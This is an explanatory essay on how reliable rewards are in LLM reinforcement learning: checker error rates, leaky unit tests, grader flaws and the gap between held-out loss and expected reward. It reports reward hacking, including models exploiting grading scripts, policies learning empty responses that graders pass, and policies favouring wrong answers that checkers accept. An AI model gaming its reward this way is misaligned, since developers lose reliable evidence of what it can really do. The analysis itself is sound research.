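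A reward model predicts people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for quality, and errors can enter at both steps. People may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and the model may mispredict what they prefer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models pick the right response, using 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

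### Checking answers

In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical signals as unit tests for code, exact matches for mathematics and checks of citations against retrieved documents. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer.

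Such a checker can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Let *p* be the share of responses that are really correct, FN the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, and FP the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Then

measured pass rate = *p*(1 − FN) + (1 − *p*)FP

The measured rate can rise without any change in *p*, as in this invented example:

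| Stage | True rate *p* | FN | FP | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| The model picks up the expected answer format | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| More of its wrong answers also pass | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| It then gets worse at the problems | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The measured rate rises by 12 points while *p* stays at 0.40. Even in the last row, where the model is worse than it was at the start, the measured rate is 8 points above its starting value.

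An inaccurate checker produces a false gain like this only when its error rates shift. Training can shift them because it changes the responses. If FN and FP stay fixed, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − FN − FP). With the error rates in the first row, a true gain of 10 points would then appear as 8.5, so the checker would understate progress.

A developer who watches only the reward can't tell these cases apart. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect wrong responses that the verifier accepted. The paper's remedy also requires audits, in which someone determines whether a sample of responses is really correct.

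The factor (1 − FN − FP) also scales the learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that GRPO's group baseline removes the constant part of the error and leaves the true reward multiplied by this factor. If the factor is positive, random errors mostly slow learning down. If it is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. In one experiment covered by the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small labelled sample and adjusts the gradient for them, on the assumption that the factor is positive.

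In practice, answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones. They rejected 22% on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on general science questions. They also did worse on stronger models' answers, which is a problem for using them to train stronger models. A typical failure was treating "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers.

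*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 38.5%, but that is a share of the rejected responses, whereas FN is a share of the correct ones. The paper found that 87,000 of 226,000 responses a checker had marked wrong were correct. If a model solves 85% of its problems and the checker rejects 11% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones, about 38% of the rejections are mistakes.

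These rejections also waste training data. Early in a GRPO run, the checker found no correct rollout for about half the prompts, so the rollouts for those prompts had no reward differences to learn from. Using language-model graders, Xu and colleagues estimated that about 35% of prompts actually had no correct rollout.

Small choices in the checking software can greatly change which correct answers it accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Models don't write stray full stops as often as Xin's program did, so these figures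 aren't error rates for a training run, but they show that a model could gain many points on some checkers by changing its punctuation.

Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the correct answer. One checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals but also lets 10,001 pass when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

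### Running unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are a proxy for correctness on every possible input, and they tend to err by accepting wrong programs, since a program can pass when the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, using 80 times as many tests in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%.

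Wrong code passes tests more often when an attacker looks for gaps in them than in ordinary attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found a passing but wrong patch for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches from ordinary attempts that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that 4 were wrong. It gives a false-positive rate of 6.5% for a sample of 101 programs written from scratch for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

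Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made the comparison in the invented table with a real model. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks with two different rewards, five runs each. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about a hundred. The runs on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On held-out tasks, scored with the larger set, the runs trained on the larger set scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The extra reward therefore reflected no measurable gain in skill, though training on the original tests did little harm. The wrong programs that earned reward were of kinds the untrained model already wrote, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps. Longer runs or larger models could behave differently.

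Added tests can themselves be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had run into faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut false positives from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.5%. Tests written by a language model can also miss errors, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) gives examples from a training run in which wrong patches passed because the model's tests covered too little.

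### Model graders and rubrics

A program that compares strings can't grade an explanation of a diagnosis. Developers can instead ask another language model to grade the response, giving it the question and perhaps a reference answer. For open-ended tasks, they often add a rubric, a list of criteria specific to that prompt. A medical rubric might have one criterion for telling the patient to seek urgent care and another for naming a drug interaction. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria met.

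Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several graders. The last column gives the factor by which fixed errors shrink a true gain.

| Grader | Material | FP | FN | 1 − FN − FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Answers, with corrupted ones as the negatives | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
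| Weak language model | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak language model | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Language-model graders err mostly by accepting responses they should reject, although AceMath is a clear exception. The rubric figures measure agreement with a panel of frontier models, so they don't count mistakes that the grader and the panel share. Graders do share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier graders voting together were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Some graders also pass responses that contain no answer, such as a lone colon, and a policy can learn to produce such responses during training.

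Even a perfect grader will reward the wrong thing if the rubric is poor. If the rubric leaves out a drug interaction, an answer that ignores it can still get full marks. In one comparison from the survey, policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while those trained on rubrics written with one scored 35.9. A better grader can't close that gap, because it comes from the rubrics.

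Tu and colleagues recommend using a programmatic check where one exists. Adding a second check by a language model can improve results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a language model only to review the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Training took 25.7% longer than with the rules alone, but the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0%.

### Rewards for each step

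A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, for example by guessing or by making two sign errors that cancel out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward for the outcome can't distinguish these answers from ones reached by sound reasoning. Rewarding them is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not if the goal is only a correct number.

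A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In principle, it can credit the steps before a mistake and penalise only the mistake, so its signal could be more precise than one reward for the whole rollout and match good reasoning more closely.

Somebody has to label the steps, which is harder than comparing final answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of step judgements, are wrong. Process reward models can also respond to a proof's style. When researchers trained a policy against one of them and then rephrased the policy's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. In another experiment, a policy whose only reward came from a process reward model fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The researchers avoided this by using the process model only when every rollout in a group had failed, which is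 when GRPO would otherwise have no signal.

### Outcomes in an environment

Agents use tools over many steps to change something outside the conversation, for example by editing a code repository, filling in a spreadsheet or booking a flight. The reward usually comes from a script that checks the final state, such as whether the repository's tests pass or a file has the right contents.

This is closer to the real goal than an opinion about the agent's text. But the script checks only what its author thought to include. An agent that fills in the right cell and deletes the next sheet gets the full reward unless the script checks both. The agent may also be able to reach the script or the files it reads. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models exploited such scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Better scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task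 success rate. These figures come from evaluations, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how such errors affect agents during training.

Judging an agent's intermediate actions raises the same difficulties as process rewards. *RLAnything* (2026) trains a reward model for agents that operate a desktop computer. The paper tests the model's predictions of success against actual outcomes. The environment doesn't label individual steps as good or bad, so the paper tests the model's ratings of steps against the majority vote of eight judgements by a larger model.

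### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the result of training?

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose one by its benchmark score. These scores have a poor record of predicting results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

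RewardBench 2 was meant to do better, and it does for one use, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

For reinforcement learning, the relationship was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built on a different model family from the model being trained. The reported results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline.

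*R-Align* (2026) tracked two training runs, each with a different grader. The graders had similar scores on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy kept improving with one grader but collapsed with the other.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement by the score of another reward model, but saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the responses.

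They also offer an explanation. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes about responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect on training. It also usually doesn't matter whether a bad response gets a very low score or a fairly low one, since training makes it less likely either way.

Some errors in a reward model even help training. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages of the first two are 1.44 and 1.24. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on each response is its probability times its advantage, which gives 0.014 for the best response and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The push on the mediocre response is 26 times as large, so that response can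 crowd out the best one for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would avoid this.

Partial credit can also teach a model only part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints (starting with a verb, for example) in the same response. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving a reward of 0.5 for each could leave it satisfying only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it met both could teach it both.

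Accuracy does predict results in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the two in simulated robot tasks, where the simulator supplies the true outcome and the test episodes resemble those in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more closely with PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. A benchmark score seems good enough to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among decent ones. Similarly, a trained answer checker called xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based one, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

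### Rewards that define the goal

A proof checker comes closest to a reward without errors. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can verify every step of a proof. If the goal is to prove a given formal statement, acceptance by the kernel is very nearly the goal itself, no matter how strange the proof looks or how the model found it.

Proof checkers can have software faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had relied on the bug. Developers can fix such bugs once they find them.

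The harder problem is translating the theorem people care about, which is usually stated in ordinary mathematics, into a formal language such as Lean. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a translation that overlooks this can make a hard problem easy or impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems, including several versions of the same benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of which may be harmless, and for 398 they produced a machine-checked proof that the statement was defective.

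Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because any statement can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that had passed a comparison with the original text. But its assumptions contradicted each other, so its proof showed nothing. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes using a GPT-6 Astra agent to look for flaws in the paper's own Lean code for several hours. The agent found one statement that didn't match its source in the literature, and another that matched its source but was false because the source was wrong.

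Whether a reward defines the goal or stands in for it depends on the goal as well as the reward. For a chess engine trained to win, the result of the game defines the goal. On a maths problem, a final number that matches the reference answer defines a correct answer, apart from checker errors, but only stands in for sound reasoning. Unit tests stand in for a working program, and a preference score stands in for a response that serves the person who asked. If the reward defines the goal, a higher pass rate on new problems is the improvement the developer wanted. Otherwise, the developer needs a second measurement that training didn't optimise.

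## What counts as a gain: held-out loss and expected reward

The sentence "reinforcement learning improved the model" can make four different claims:

1. The reward rose during training.
2. The reward also rose on new prompts.
3. The model got better at the task.
4. Reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

A rising training curve supports only the claim about training, because the model may have seen each prompt many times and learned answers specific to those prompts. Developers can check for this by setting some prompts aside, much as they set aside examples in SFT, and scoring the model's responses to them. But the same procedure scores both sets of responses, so unit tests that pass wrong programs will inflate the reward on both. The claim about the task therefore needs a separate measurement. To credit reinforcement learning with a gain, developers also need to know what the model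 would have scored without it, or after some other training that used the same amount of compute.

Researchers can easily establish one of these claims and report another. For instance, the comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that R1 is better at competition mathematics, but we can't infer much from it about how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### The argument and its premises

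The argument that gains from reinforcement learning are harder to verify compares what the two methods optimise:

- SFT lowers a loss, which developers can also measure on held-out examples from the same fixed distribution.
- Measuring that loss is cheap, because the model only has to process existing text, and precise, because every token contributes a number.
- Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, an average over responses that the policy itself writes. Every new version of the model has to generate fresh responses before anyone can measure it.
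- Each response often yields one bit of information, pass or fail.
- The reward is only as valid as the procedure that computes it.
- Success at reinforcement learning's own objective is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than success at SFT's own objective.

Most of the premises are true. The weak point is the word "improvement" in the conclusion, because a lower held-out loss isn't the same as better answers.

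### Better imitation and better answers

Held-out loss measures how much probability the model gives to answers someone else wrote. It can get worse while the model's own answers get better. Suppose ten held-out problems each have a one-token answer, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 on all ten. After more SFT, that probability rises to 0.95 on eight of the problems and falls to 0.01 on the other two.

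| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 76% |
| Average held-out loss | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Solved at least once in 64 samples (pass@64) | 100% | 89% |

The model now answers correctly more often, but the loss has nearly doubled. The negative logarithm of 0.01 is 4.6, so two confident mistakes add more to the loss than eight improvements remove.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025; ICLR 2026), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found the same divergence in real models. They fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them further with GRPO. In all, they trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. When they repeated the same SFT examples for more epochs (passes through the data), average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks kept rising, but the loss on held-out solutions also rose, eventually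 sharply.

Choosing an SFT model by benchmark score would therefore give a different result from choosing one by loss. Kang and colleagues found that the model with the best benchmark score often wasn't the best one after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs of SFT gave better scores than two, but worse results after GRPO. SFT on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but GRPO then improved them less. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

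Held-out loss and pass@64 (the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts) predicted the final ranking much better. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the results after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

| SFT models compared | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, same data source, different amounts and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
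| Mistral NeMo 12B, same data source, different amounts and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, different selections of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, different selections of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The ten-problem example suggests why. On the two problems where the correct answer has fallen to 1%, most groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct answer, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. Held-out loss and pass@64 both reflect that drop, while in pass@1 the gains on the other eight problems outweigh it.

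The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because Kang and colleagues couldn't use it there. If one model trained on short solutions and another on long ones, each model's loss on any validation set depends partly on how closely that set resembles its training data. Pass rates avoid this bias because both models can attempt the same problems.

The results are limited to mathematics, and each final score is the best from at least four runs and several checkpoints. Kang and colleagues also left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model out of the correlations because its versions all reached about the same level after reinforcement learning, regardless of how SFT had changed their scores.

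Memorising the training data doesn't reliably signal lower test scores either, at least in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 long worked solutions for 128 epochs. They compared it with the same model trained once on 51,200 solutions, so both processed the same number of examples. The model that repeated 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 points higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and its scores stopped improving only when it had completely memorised the training text. Kopiczko and colleagues present this as an open problem. The result is unexpected under the usual rule that memorising training data harms performance on new problems.

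Held-out loss can still help predict answer quality. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, then on chess puzzles, first by SFT and then by GRPO. The pretraining loss on held-out games predicted how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The pattern also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. The chess pretraining used at most 52 billion tokens from a corpus of 54 billion, so the models had little or no repeated text to memorise. Lower loss seems to go with better answers under those conditions, but not when SFT repeats a small dataset many times.

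Held-out loss also covers only the kind of text in the held-out set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%, and it did worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The loss on held-out mathematics solutions couldn't have revealed these declines, so a developer would have to run the other tests to find them, just as after reinforcement learning. Some of the decline may be due to answer format, because the model scored zero on a yes-or-no test, where guessing would get some questions right.

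Held-out loss is a convenient measure of success for SFT, but it measures how well the model imitates. In the Llama experiments by Kang and colleagues, the model was trained to imitate text from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so a falling loss meant that it assigned more probability to what those models wrote.

### Pass rate on held-out prompts

In reinforcement learning, the average reward on prompts kept out of training is a close counterpart to held-out loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* to study how performance grows with computation, in experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They held out 1,000 random prompts from about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each held-out prompt, and an automated checker marked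 them.

Each measurement takes 16,000 responses of up to about 14,000 tokens each. A training step in most of the runs used 768 rollouts, so one measurement needs as many responses as 21 training steps, and measuring every 100 steps adds about a fifth to the generation work. Computing the loss on 1,000 example answers requires no generation. Anyone with enough compute for the training run can probably handle the additional measurements.

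More computation can also make up for how little information each response carries. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, and when the model succeeds only 1% of the time, it carries 0.08 bits on average. But with 16,000 responses and a pass rate near 60%, random sampling of the responses alone leaves a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues found larger differences between whole training runs. When they repeated their main recipe, ScaleRL, three times, its estimated performance ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and they treat differences below two points as uncertain.

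They describe the growth of the pass rate R with computation C by an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its fitted values are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.218, and 0.218 to the power 1.70 is 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its eventual gain.

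| GPU-hours | (C_mid / C)^B | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,909 | 1 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 0.244 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 98% |

Curves like this help in judging gains because the better of two methods can depend on when they are compared. Khatri and colleagues trained one version of their recipe with responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000. According to the fitted curves, at 2,542 GPU-hours the version with shorter responses had made half of its eventual gain, while the version with longer responses had made only 6% of its own. But the longer responses led to a higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.610. A developer who stopped both runs early would have picked the version with the lower ceiling.

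Some differences between ceilings come from details unrelated to the reward. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer.

### How far the curves extrapolate

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for the longest run to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The new measurements closely matched the prediction. This is encouraging, but it was not a very hard test, because less than 5% of the total gain on the fitted curve remained for the second half of the run. That would be about three percentage points even if the model had started at a pass rate of zero, so a forecast of no further change would also have come close.

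Predicting the ceiling is much riskier, because the result depends on the shape of curve the researcher assumes. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same data, they got a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the estimate fell to 0.74 when they left out the measurements before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, which is a good reason to prefer it for this run. Shen and colleagues note more generally that a sigmoid's ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run goes on long enough to level off. Most of their own runs didn't level off, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computation instead.

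Cheng and colleagues tested both shapes on ordinary benchmarks, whose problems don't come from the training set. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base by GRPO, once on mathematics problems alone and once with coding problems added. They fitted the curves to scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice as much computation. The curves predicted later scores well on the mathematics benchmarks and on the average over all five benchmarks, but much less reliably on coding and planning.

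The straight line better followed the run on mathematics alone, where it corresponds to a gain of about four points on the 2024 AIME for each doubling of computation. The sigmoid usually better followed the run with coding problems, which was levelling off. Over the first 200 steps, the two shapes had been nearly indistinguishable.

The fitted ceilings can't be taken at face value. For the run with coding problems, fits to the same scores predict a ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench of 48.5% if the horizontal axis is GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is training steps. For the run on mathematics alone, the predicted ceiling on LiveCodeBench is 100%, with the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as limits on performance.

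Reward on held-out prompts is thus about as predictable as held-out loss, over a moderate range and on problems like those in training. An increase shows that the model earns more reward on new prompts, but little beyond that, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems and the same kind of checker marks them. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, progress on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on held-out prompts was still rising.

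### Training on the test set

If a model can memorise its training problems, a test on held-out ones should expose it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which appeared in the *Findings of ACL* in 2026, examined how much this precaution matters by deliberately breaking it. They trained one model on a benchmark's training problems and another, which they call the oracle, on the test problems themselves. Then they tested both on the test problems. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

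gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

A large gap means that seeing the test problems in advance helped a lot. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four benchmarks. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams. The SFT column for the training split shows results for a model trained to imitate full worked solutions.

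| Benchmark | Before training | RL, training split | RL, test split | SFT, training split | SFT, test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

The gap for reinforcement learning is below 1% on all four benchmarks. The gap for SFT on MATH is (64.2 − 42.0)/64.2, or about 35%, and SFT's gaps range from 5% to 36% across both model sizes. Reinforcement learning also had a near-zero gap with DAPO, with a Llama model and on three further sets of reasoning questions.

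Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are too similar for the usual split to distinguish strong generalisation from weak. They may be right, but the same result would appear if reinforcement learning had taught the model something general that worked equally well on both sets, or if it had mostly brought out an ability or habit the model already had, since nearly any problems of the right kind might do that. Training on a tenth of the MATH training set was enough to reach 73.6%, compared with 74.0% for the whole set, which fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it.

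The name "oracle" is also misleading. A model that had memorised the test answers would score close to 100%, but the reinforcement learning oracle still got 26% of the MATH test problems wrong after five epochs of training on them. This training raised its score by only 5.2 points over the untrained model, and raised the smaller 3-billion-parameter model's score by 2.4 points. The gap vanishes here partly because the training taught the model so little about any particular problem. This is reassuring in one respect, because it means that in runs like these, memorised prompts are a minor worry and a rise in reward during training is likely to carry over to similar new prompts.

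The SFT comparison deserves less weight than the table suggests. SFT on the training split left the model 12 to 27 points below the untrained model on every benchmark, and SFT on the test problems beat the untrained model only on DeepScaler, by one point. The gap is therefore mostly between models that SFT made worse, though SFT can also improve a model. The fine-tuning by Cheng and colleagues raised a different Qwen model from 75.5% to 87.7% on 500 MATH problems. The HeadQA figures probably also contain an error, since the scores for SFT on the test split match the untrained model's to two decimal places at both model sizes.

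Chen and colleagues then ran stress tests to look for weaknesses that the ordinary test split would miss.

Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The 7-billion-parameter models had nearly the same average scores, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but their scores on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%. The model that scored 64% had trained on those problems. On a separate test, training on the hardest level raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on that level from 50.0% to 52.5%, and the smaller model's from 22.5% to 47.5%. The scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 problems per level, so neither result is precise. Chen and colleagues also chose the checkpoints by their scores on this test.

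For the distribution test, they trained on 2,000 problems that were close together in meaning, measured by a program that turns sentences into vectors. They then tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. In the first four groups, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the untrained one by 7.25, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 points. In the most distant group it did 2.5 points worse, but that is only two problems out of 80, which is thin evidence that training did harm. There is better evidence that the gain shrinks with distance, because it shrank at every step in both this model and the smaller one.

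The last test used problems with altered rules. One redefined average speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The model ignored the new definition and answered 60. On these problems, the larger trained model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. The drop is large, but Chen and colleagues give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made this weakness worse, left it unchanged or partly repaired it.

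The distribution test is the most useful of these for judging a claimed gain. A real gain of seven points on problems that resemble the training set is weak evidence of a gain on other kinds of problems. This is also true of SFT, as the collapse in instruction-following after fine-tuning on mathematics shows.

### The asymmetry that remains

Taken one at a time, the premises support a weaker contrast than the argument needs. Reinforcement learning has a held-out measure of its own objective. Measuring it takes more compute than measuring a held-out loss, but not prohibitively more, and sampling more responses makes up for how little information each one provides. In some ways it's the better measure. Researchers can use it to compare models that trained on different data or use different tokenizers, which they can't safely do with a loss. And if the goal is correct answers, a pass rate from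 an accurate checker is much more direct evidence than the probability a model assigns to somebody else's solution.

The validity of a held-out loss depends on the quality of its examples, just as the validity of a reward depends on its scoring procedure. If the example answers contain mistakes, a model can lower its loss by giving those mistakes more probability.

The remaining difference between held-out loss and expected reward is who writes the text being measured. In SFT, the held-out answers exist before training starts, and the only way to lower the loss on them is to give them more probability. A lower loss therefore reliably shows something modest, that the model has become better at imitating answers of that kind. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses, and training strengthens whichever ones score well, including those that score well by mistake. If the checker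 accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to give it, and testing on held-out prompts won't reveal the error because the checker will accept it there too. A higher reward on new prompts would show something more interesting, that the answers are better, but only if the scoring procedure is still as accurate on the new responses as it was on the old ones, and training can make it less accurate.

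This also changes which tests a developer can still use. After SFT on worked solutions, an answer checker can serve as an independent test, because training never selected responses for passing it. SFT may still change how often the checker errs, for instance by teaching a new answer format, but it doesn't select for responses that the checker wrongly accepts. After reinforcement learning against the same checker, the model has been trained to pass it, so the developer needs a different test or a careful audit of the responses that passed.

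## When the score rises and quality does not

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward still means better responses. The reward that training raises is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the developer wants. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation more strictly, as the true reward falling while the proxy reward rises. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

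Reward hacking usually means that the policy collects reward by exploiting an error in the scoring procedure, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Some researchers define it by the outcome instead. Moya and colleagues, following a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, say that reward hacking has occurred between two points in a training run if the reward is higher at the later point and the true objective is lower. Under the usual definition, a policy can hack its reward while its responses improve overall, because it may also be learning real skills.

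Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns things that are specific to its training examples. Three measurements tell them apart:

| | Reward on training prompts | Same reward on new prompts | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
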